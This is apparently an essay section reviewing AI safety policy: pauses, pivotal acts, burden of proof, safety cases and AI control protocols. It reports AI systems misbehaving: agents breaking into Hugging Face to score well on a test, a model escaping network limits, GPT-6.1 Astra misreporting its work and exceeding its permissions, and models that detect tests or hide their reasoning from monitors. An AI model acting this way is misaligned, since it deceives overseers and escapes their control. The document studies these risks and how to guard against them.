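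ARIA then dropped a large part of the plan. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills. He moved the programme towards open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and proposed a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a demonstration.

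Ammann, the programme's new director, says in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million went from the cancelled work to the tools. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and has therefore turned the programme towards societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware already in wide use, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA opened a further funding round on 4 September 2026.

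MIRI and ARIA both gave up hope of having their preferred solution ready in time. MIRI now campaigns for a halt, while ARIA is using methods from the one-try side to make society better at withstanding attacks, a goal the many-try side shares.

### When AI systems write the proofs

People used to need highly specialised skills to verify even simple programs, and the work grew quickly with the size of the program. AI systems are removing much of the need for that skill and labour. Ammann cites work on Olympiad-level formal mathematics, and expects many AI agents working together to produce proofs far larger than any so far. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while code can pass tests by handling only the cases they include.

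But a system can still exploit a bad specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI system could supply a flawless proof that it does. The user forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Anyone using the sorting program would notice the problem within seconds, but a similar omission in a specification for running a power grid might stay hidden until the conditions that expose it arrived.

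Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust in a system depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to check. AI can help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them, or finding cases where two versions disagree. Any of these could have caught the empty list. These methods help less when people have not decided what they want, or cannot tell whether the system offering the criticism is trying to help. Ammann concedes that the value of frontier models' help depends on whether they stay reasonably steerable until 2030, and lists this as an open question.

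Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes one bottleneck but leaves the harder one mostly in place. Easier proofs will help most where the specification is short and precise, as in cryptography or operating systems. They will help least with an AI agent that has broad freedom to act in the world, because its specification would be long and imprecise.

### If the full proof never arrives

A partial guarantee is valuable when it covers the part that everything else relies on. A programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, put formally verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attack by expert testers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar targets for AI, such as chips with a remote off switch, chips that stop working after a set time, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An off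 switch is a recovery tool, and verifying it would guard against the kind of failure that ended the Viking 1 mission.

Partial theory can also make tests more informative. In the earlier example, passing a trial that an untrustworthy Bob would pass nine times in ten raised confidence in him to only 53 per cent. If an incomplete theory of how Bob thinks let the town design a trial that an untrustworthy Bob would pass only half the time, passing it would raise confidence to 67 per cent. That would still be too low to justify making him dictator.

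Developing a theory good enough to trust at a critical try is more ambitious, and its success depends on how much time there is. For Soares, progress would require several teams to show that they could hand-write small programs that do part of what trained networks do, and predict strange failures before seeing them. Regulators could then listen to the teams' arguments about which system was safe to build next. He doesn't expect this to happen at the current pace. A halt would give such teams more time, and without their work regulators would have little basis for deciding when to end the halt.

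## Pauses and pivotal acts: stopping before the critical try

No laboratory has a theory or a proof that it could trust at a critical try, so people on the one-try side mostly conclude that developers should wait. But "there is no second chance" does not imply "stop" on its own. Each policy that people have built on it needs further premises:

- Waiting makes sense if failure is reasonably likely, if researchers can use the time to make it less likely, and if the added safety is worth more than the benefits people forgo.
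- Making other developers wait too makes sense if some of them are close behind and no more careful.
- Doing this by treaty works only if governments agree in time and inspectors can catch cheats.
- Doing it by a pivotal act works only if one group has an AI system powerful enough to stop everyone else, and has aligned it well enough to let it try.

Yudkowsky is sure that other developers will be close behind. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that if all the leading developers held back together, they would only delay the danger. Chips would keep spreading and algorithms would keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups would become able to build a lethal system. To prevent this, progress in both hardware and software would have to stop completely, everywhere on Earth.

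### What a pivotal act would involve

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as a single very large task, carried out with an AI system, that prevents other people from building an unaligned system that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it because he thinks it would take slightly more power than the real act, and because he thinks any real candidate would be politically unmentionable.

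He uses the example to test alignment proposals. He thinks a method does not solve the problem unless it could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world, because otherwise another developer will build something dangerous a few months later.

He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are roughly as capable as the group that wants to stop them. If people could stop them without AI, they could do so now. He thinks a system that can do what people cannot is too powerful to be harmless by default. The group also couldn't practice, since the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt.

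A pivotal act is therefore itself a critical try. The group has to run a system that could kill everyone in order to stop anyone from running another one later. If five other developers would each build a dangerous system, with an independent 20 per cent chance of catastrophe each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 67 per cent. A group that acted before any of them would reduce the overall danger even if its own act had a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

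### Critch's objections

AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized such plans in his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argues that a group that means to force everyone else to stop will look like a threat to them. This gives rivals a reason to hurry and leaves outsiders little reason to trust the group or work with it. The plan also strains trust inside the group, because its members are preparing to override other people's control of their own property.

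These effects can reverse the result of the calculation above. Suppose the plan makes the five rivals rush, raising each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to 30 per cent, and the group has only a one-in-three chance of acting first. The total risk is then about 69 per cent, slightly worse than if nobody had made the plan. The figures are invented, but they show that a pivotal act's value depends heavily on how others react to the plan, which Yudkowsky hardly discusses in his list.

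Critch also thinks the usual argument confuses an outcome with an act. The world may need to reach a point where nobody builds dangerous AI, but many people and institutions could get it there together. For example, one laboratory could demonstrate the danger, chipmakers could build monitoring into their products, and governments could require its use. Christiano made a similar point in his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He thinks aligned systems could lower the risk without any single act being decisive, by speeding up alignment research and convincingly showing what unaligned systems can do.

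A comment on *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, another writer's shorter version of Yudkowsky's list, is a small piece of evidence for the distrust Critch describes. The commenter wanted the whole section on pivotal acts removed as "wildly inappropriate" for technology executives or military leaders. The writer kept the section but cut the mention of burning GPUs.

The main reply to Critch is that a process with many participants will be too slow. Yudkowsky allows only about two years before other developers catch up with the first, and governments rarely agree that quickly. Recent events give this reply some support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

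But the pivotal act also has a timing problem, because it depends on somebody first aligning a very powerful system. Yudkowsky's list is about why nobody is on course to do that. By his account, no group could safely carry out a pivotal act today, so slow cooperation is the only one of the two that anyone can start on. MIRI's turn towards a treaty is consistent with this.

### What the main calls ask for

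In March 2023, signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* dropped the fixed period and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

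MIRI's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, proposes how to implement a pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips to enforce the limit. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The draft therefore covers both hardware and software, the two areas where Yudkowsky said progress would have to stop. MIRI concedes that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

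More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, ask for much less in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They want the US government to help build the means of slowing down in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the statement's reference to tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

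Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score well on a security test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

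Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, and said that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

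People could recover from a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so Amodei's immediate worry fits the many-try view. However, he expects the possible damage to keep growing.

| Call | What prompts it | How long | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratories racing to build systems they can't understand or control | At least six months | Confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable |
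| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | The prospect of superintelligence | No fixed period | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | The same, with misuse and conflict between states | No fixed period | Development can proceed without these risks |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The prospect of automated AI research | None yet; it asks for the ability to slow down | None given |
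| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack | Possibly "an extra year or two" | Companies take adequate time over safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm it |

A laboratory could support the July statement and still oppose every other call in the table. Support for "slowing down" in 2026 is broad partly because the phrase covers both a new monitoring tool and an international ban.

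### Waiting periods and proposed bans

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. It includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would require a company that had trained a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and may lengthen it. Amodei also wants the law to set safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further.

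A fixed wait has the most effect when progress is fastest. If a new generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations in a year from about four to three and a half. If AI systems could build a successor in a week, the same wait would reduce it from 52 to about 17, and a 60-day wait would reduce it to about five. The rule is therefore better at slowing runaway progress than at slowing progress today. It also doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is, and staff could use older models to keep working on the next one during the wait.

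Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November until at least January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, imposed pauses on itself earlier in the year after its agents misbehaved.

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the proposal as evolving limits alongside shared safety standards. Such a limit would permit systems more capable than people, so it would satisfy someone on the one-try side only if Altman and Brockman could show that the critical threshold lies above it.

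Some politicians want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. American legislation has mostly stalled so far, but the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the change could get a bill through Congress, though the White House may not welcome it.

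### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause on training doesn't stop progress in chips and algorithms. Suppose that each year this progress triples the effective computing power that a given sum buys. After a two-year ban on large training runs, the first new run could be nine times the size of the last one before the ban. Developers would cross in one step a range they might otherwise have crossed gradually, without the chance to study the systems in between. This would undermine Christiano's main reason for optimism, which is that no method has to work across the whole gap at once.

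Governments could prevent the jump by raising the limit in small steps when the ban ended. This would work as long as the treaty lasted, but if it collapsed, everyone could use the accumulated chips and algorithms together. MIRI's draft addresses that danger by also restricting research. The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because chips are bulky and few companies can make the best ones, while a better algorithm may fit in an email.

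Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, suggested a kind of slowdown that makes this problem worse. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies would then keep making progress internally. On the one-try view, the dangerous system would still exist, and on the many-try view, the public would get no practice with it.

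### Those who do not pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they can't.

A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months working on its safeguards without falling behind its rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how Amodei wants to protect America's lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and guarding against the theft of models. This makes his third step harder, because he is asking China to cooperate on safety while asking the United States to hold China back. The state-run Global Times called his September proposal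 an attempt to preserve American dominance, a view that people in Beijing could share even if they believe AI is dangerous.

Amodei grants that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees, rates the lead higher than Amodei does, and thinks the worry about China would be manageable if it were the only one. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If the answer is yes, Amodei's disagreement with MIRI is about whether a treaty is achievable. If it is no, his argument depends on his other two reasons, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build powerful AI safely.

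Whether building the system first is an advantage also depends on one's view of the risk. If nobody can control the system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and other countries should fear its failure more than its success. If all the competitors believed this, none of them would want to continue while the others stopped. They keep racing partly because each thinks it has a fair chance of succeeding. Stronger evidence from alignment research that their chances are poor could therefore make a treaty easier to reach.

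Even then, each country would want to know that the others had stopped. Embedded evaluators are an early and comparatively easy test of such checks because the companies invited them in. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, and METR has already reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But rival governments would have more to hide than AI companies, and Mowshowitz says that even the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

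### Knowing when to resume

A pause can end on a set date or when developers meet a condition. A date is easy to check, but the systems may be no safer by then. A condition such as "scientific consensus on safety" addresses the right question, but nobody has said how large a majority would count or what evidence would persuade it. Opponents of AI could withhold agreement forever, and an impatient government could declare the condition met. Soares's worry that regulators can't tell real solutions from fake ones applies here too.

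How long a pause should last also depends on how researchers will use the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

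This worry fits the one-try view, but the remedy fits the many-try view, because Amodei expects failures in today's models to teach developers what they need to know before the dangerous ones arrive. Yudkowsky would not expect a year or two to be enough, since even his hundred years included unlimited retries. A two-year pause might leave his critical try about as dangerous as before.

### If AI proves controllable

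In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Restrictions strict enough to stop everyone from building advanced AI would leave a few actors in control of whatever AI remained. They would also discourage widespread use, which is how people learn to manage AI on the many-try view.

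A needless pause would do more harm than its defenders usually acknowledge when they weigh a few years' delay against the loss of everything. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and many people in the same position would die if medical research were delayed. Governments might also find it hard to dismantle a treaty body with power over the world's chips. These harms are still far smaller than extinction, so the case for a pause holds if it would meaningfully lower the chance of extinction, which it could not do if that chance was already negligible.

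Some researchers doubt even the more modest warnings. When Anthropic warned in 2026 that AI might soon begin to improve itself, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the big companies were all joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. METR's finding has since provided outside evidence of the acceleration, but not that it will run out of control.

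The objection is much weaker against measures that are easy to reverse. If a 60-day wait proves unnecessary, Congress can repeal it, and the companies will have lost some months. The July statement would be even less disruptive, because it only calls for the means to slow down.

### Slowing down to learn

Someone who expects many tries can also want developers to slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said developers might have to pace themselves to give "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* lists better security around biological laboratories among the precautions that extra time could allow. Anthropic says its delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal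 systems.

Learning from a failure also takes time. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and METR published its investigation on 26 August, 36 days later. With a 14-day wait from the day of disclosure, a company's next model could have been working on its successor before anyone outside the company had explained what went wrong. A 60-day wait would have left 24 days to act on the findings.

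The two sides disagree about a full halt. On the many-try view, people learn to manage more capable systems by using them, and a halt would leave none to use. MIRI's draft would keep today's applications available, so developers could still learn from failures in those applications, but only about systems no more capable than the ones they already had.

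## Demanding a safety argument before training or release

A narrower policy than halting all developers is to let each one continue if it first makes a convincing argument that its next training run or release is safe. The policy's strictness depends on who has to prove what, and on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive. The developer has to keep the model in the laboratory if it must show that the model is safe, but can release it if critics must show that it is dangerous.

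Where the burden of proof should fall depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let *L* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, *C* the harm from holding back a safe one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should release the model unless it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a wrongful release is a thousand times worse, the developer should hold the model back unless the probability of danger is below about one in a thousand.

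People who hold the one-try view set *L* extremely high for the most powerful systems, so they want the developer to show that those systems are safe. Those who hold the many-try view expect people to repair most of the harm, so they think a delay is justified only if a critic has fairly good evidence of danger.

In 2025, OpenAI and one of its former managers disagreed about this while arguing over GPT-2, which the company had announced in February 2019 and at first withheld for fear of misuse. *How we think about safety and alignment* linked that caution to OpenAI's old belief that AI would become world-changing in one sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practice for the jump by treating weak systems as if they were much more dangerous. OpenAI now expects gradual progress.

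Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this history. He said the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each step, as its current philosophy recommends, and that nobody had based the caution on expecting a sudden jump. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he thought the new account set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

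OpenAI did not state such a rule. It wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it might limit a risky model to trusted users. But it left the hard decisions to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few weeks later, is more definite. If a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before deploying it. At "Critical" capability, it needs safeguards during development too. The burden moves to the developer when a model crosses a threshold, so a lot depends on how well OpenAI measures its own models' capabilities.

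Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, but applied its strictest controls anyway. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In this case OpenAI treated doubt as a reason not to go ahead, the opposite of what Brundage feared, although it took the Hugging Face attack to bring about the change.

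### What clean tests can establish

The most obvious way to show that a model is safe is to test it many times. Suppose testers give it *n* independent tasks, drawn from the conditions of real use, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of passing every task is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about one in a thousand.

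A model that failed at one task in a thousand and carried out a million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day. People can tolerate this if each failure is small and reversible, but not if a single failure could make recovery impossible.

Aviation engineers aim for critical flight software to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish a rate this low. By the rule above, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on a single computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs together, so that the others could compensate if one failed. This helps a great deal if the programs fail independently, but engineers would need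 about as much testing to confirm that they do.

The same problem affects OpenAI's plan to stack several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in a thousand would together miss one in a billion if their failures were independent. But the failures might not be independent, because a model that can predict how its developers think might use that ability to get past all three.

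Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be. Someone who watches a program run for a thousand hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running for another thousand. Knowledge of the program's design can justify more confidence, but they doubted that it could justify a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

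An AI laboratory can run many copies of a model at once, so three billion short trials would be expensive but not impossible. The larger problem is that the calculation assumes tests are a fair sample of real use, which they aren't if the model recognizes them. If the model always behaves well in tests it recognizes, only the tests it doesn't recognize are evidence of how often it would fail in use.

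| Clean trials | Limit on the failure rate if the model recognizes no tests | Limit if it recognizes 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

If the model recognizes every test, no number of tests without misbehavior can set an upper limit on how often it would misbehave after release. Testers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know exactly how many tests it has recognized.

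A good result for one version may not apply to the next version either. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning through release works best when developers release often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's changes between systems were that small. He also found it strange that the company seemed to be moving away from mathematical proof, because he thought it made sense to use every available tool.

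### How a safety case works

Because testing alone can't justify a very low failure rate, a developer also has to explain why the failure shouldn't happen. A safety case puts that explanation in writing. It consists of a claim, such as "this agent will not leak customer records", evidence, such as test results or the design of the network, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the demand for safety cases to development, including training, as well as deployment.

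*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers usually work. They define which parts of the world count as the system and state the conditions in which it will operate. They then estimate how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and add protections. They continue this work from the start of development until they retire the system.

These steps are manageable for a driverless shuttle on a single route. They are much harder for an AI agent that can browse the internet, write software and start other agents, because nobody can list the conditions it will meet or say exactly where the system ends. Long argues that anyone who applies the engineering method to advanced AI soon faces the scientific questions that MIRI's agent-foundations researchers studied.

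Developers can support a claim of safety on several grounds:

- Inability: the model is too weak to cause the harm, even when testers push it as hard as they can. Developers lose this ground as models improve.
- Control: the model may be strong enough, but containment and monitoring would stop it if it tried.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but wouldn't try to. This requires evidence about its motives, and a deceptive model would be able to fake much of that.

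*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through a control argument for a hypothetical AI agent working inside the company that built it. The claim is that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive information.

The developer first assembles a red team to attack the company's safeguards. The red team builds versions of the model that deliberately try to steal data, and runs them in an imitation of the workplace with the safeguards switched on. Because these versions are meant to behave as badly as they can, the developer no longer has to worry that a model will recognize the test and behave well.

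The developer then has to justify applying the results of this exercise to real use. It argues that the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data, so a hostile model would do no better, and that the safeguards will work at least as well in the real workplace as in the simulated one. Finally, it uses the results to make a cautious estimate of the chance of a theft.

For example, if the red team's models fail in all of 3,000 attempts, the chance of success is at most about one in a thousand per attempt. If the real agent could make ten attempts before somebody stopped it, its overall chance of success would be at most about 1 per cent. If it could make a thousand, the limit would be about 63 per cent. The claim therefore depends on how quickly people respond as well as on how strong the barriers are.

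The agent in this example is imaginary, so the sketch can't show that any real system is safe. But its claims are specific enough for critics to challenge. They could object, for instance, that a model might hide some of its ability from the red team.

They could also doubt that safeguards work as well in practice as on paper, and OpenAI's experience supports that doubt. In August 2026, the company said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September, a research model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. A safety case that relied on the August rule would have greatly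 underestimated how long the run would continue after an alert.

### From release back to training

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. A safety argument made just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also observes that risks now emerge during development.

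OpenAI's guidelines combine measures to control models with measures to make them trustworthy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of them. Under the guidelines, developers should ensure that training doesn't reward cheating, use partly trained models to attack the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model works), and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real plans.

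The guidelines also call for developers to track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and to set levels at which they would halt further progress. Tracking this would at least let them estimate how many clean trials to discount. Another measure, prompted by the slow reaction on 20 September, automatically pauses a run if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

Somebody also has to look for mistakes in the argument. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that another team member would write a dissent setting out possible flaws, and the training team would have to answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI would publish what it learned from serious incidents.

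In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice, but he would not count the result as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a developer who works from a list of risks can address every item and still miss a danger nobody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to treat any attempt at serious misbehavior as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Otherwise, a company could count a hostile model's failed attempts as successes for its safeguards and learn nothing about the model's motives.

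The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or public release. OpenAI had separately introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, described in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review between each stage and the next, from training to internal use to release.

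OpenAI still sets these standards and judges whether it has met them, and the people who can veto a training run are its own employees. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. AISI hopes to help establish best practice but does not aim to impose requirements, so only a law, such as a licensing regime, could take the final decision away from the company.

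Gathering the evidence also costs money. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models that OpenAI monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring would save that money and would probably train its models sooner. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared safety standards body by early 2027. The body could reduce this advantage if its members accept the same costs.

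### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain said it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at staying within the tasks it had permission to carry out.

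Mint notes that the model with these faults was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but can also make it push ahead when it should stop and ask. OpenAI had to choose between the added usefulness and avoiding the faults, and gave up a planned product launch.

This is good evidence that a company's internal release gate can hold under commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about who bears the burden of proof, because the tests had found misbehavior, which would have given grounds to stop even to a company that released everything until somebody demonstrated a problem. A harder case would be a model with excellent test results whose developers could not explain why those results should be believed.

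The faults also made the model a worse product. Sam Altman presented the decision as normal business, saying that the model would not have been good for users. Blocking a release is harder when a model is very useful and its faults would harm people other than the customer. The gate also stopped only the release, after OpenAI had trained the model and run it internally.

OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problems and train the same base model further, rewarding the right behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This may fix the faults, but passing a test is weaker evidence of safety after repeated attempts. If each retrained version is still deceptive and has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven passes is about 52 per cent. A safety case for the next model should therefore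 report how many earlier versions failed and what changed in the model besides its test score.

### When nobody can make the argument

Some people who want AI development to slow down oppose using safety cases to set the pace. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a policy under which outside auditors could halt a company's development if they found its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

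Asking for a safety argument before training, as OpenAI proposes, would slow development at an earlier stage, but it doesn't address Westover's point about theft. Even if a company keeps its own model safe, someone less careful could steal the method for building it.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, a strict auditor would have to reject every such model, making the policy effectively a ban, while an auditor who accepted the best available argument would approve models without good reason. Westover expects pressure to keep going to make auditors lenient, so that companies continue much as before "with a stamp of approval".

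Westover would rather start with rules that need little judgement, such as keeping new models out of AI research for six months or limiting the computing power that companies use for it. Inspectors could check compliance with either rule more easily than assess an argument about a model's motives, but both rules would restrict safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the longer run, Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment while governments try to agree on an international ban.

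Westover also concedes that a strict demand for safety cases could hold careful developers back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. A company that expects a bad result to block its next release also has less reason to run tests that might produce one, or to let outsiders use its models. The public might then know less about what the newest systems can do and feel safer than it should.

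## The case that there are many tries

Westover concedes that rules that keep new models out of use can also keep people from learning about them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a general theory around drawbacks of this kind in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He wrote about chemicals, nuclear reactors and medicine, but people who expect many tries at AI safety reason in much the same way.

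### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky compares two strategies for staying safe. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it. Resilience means coping with dangers that nobody predicted and recovering from them. A regulator that bans a drug until its maker has proved it safe relies on anticipation. An industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease gives society resilience.

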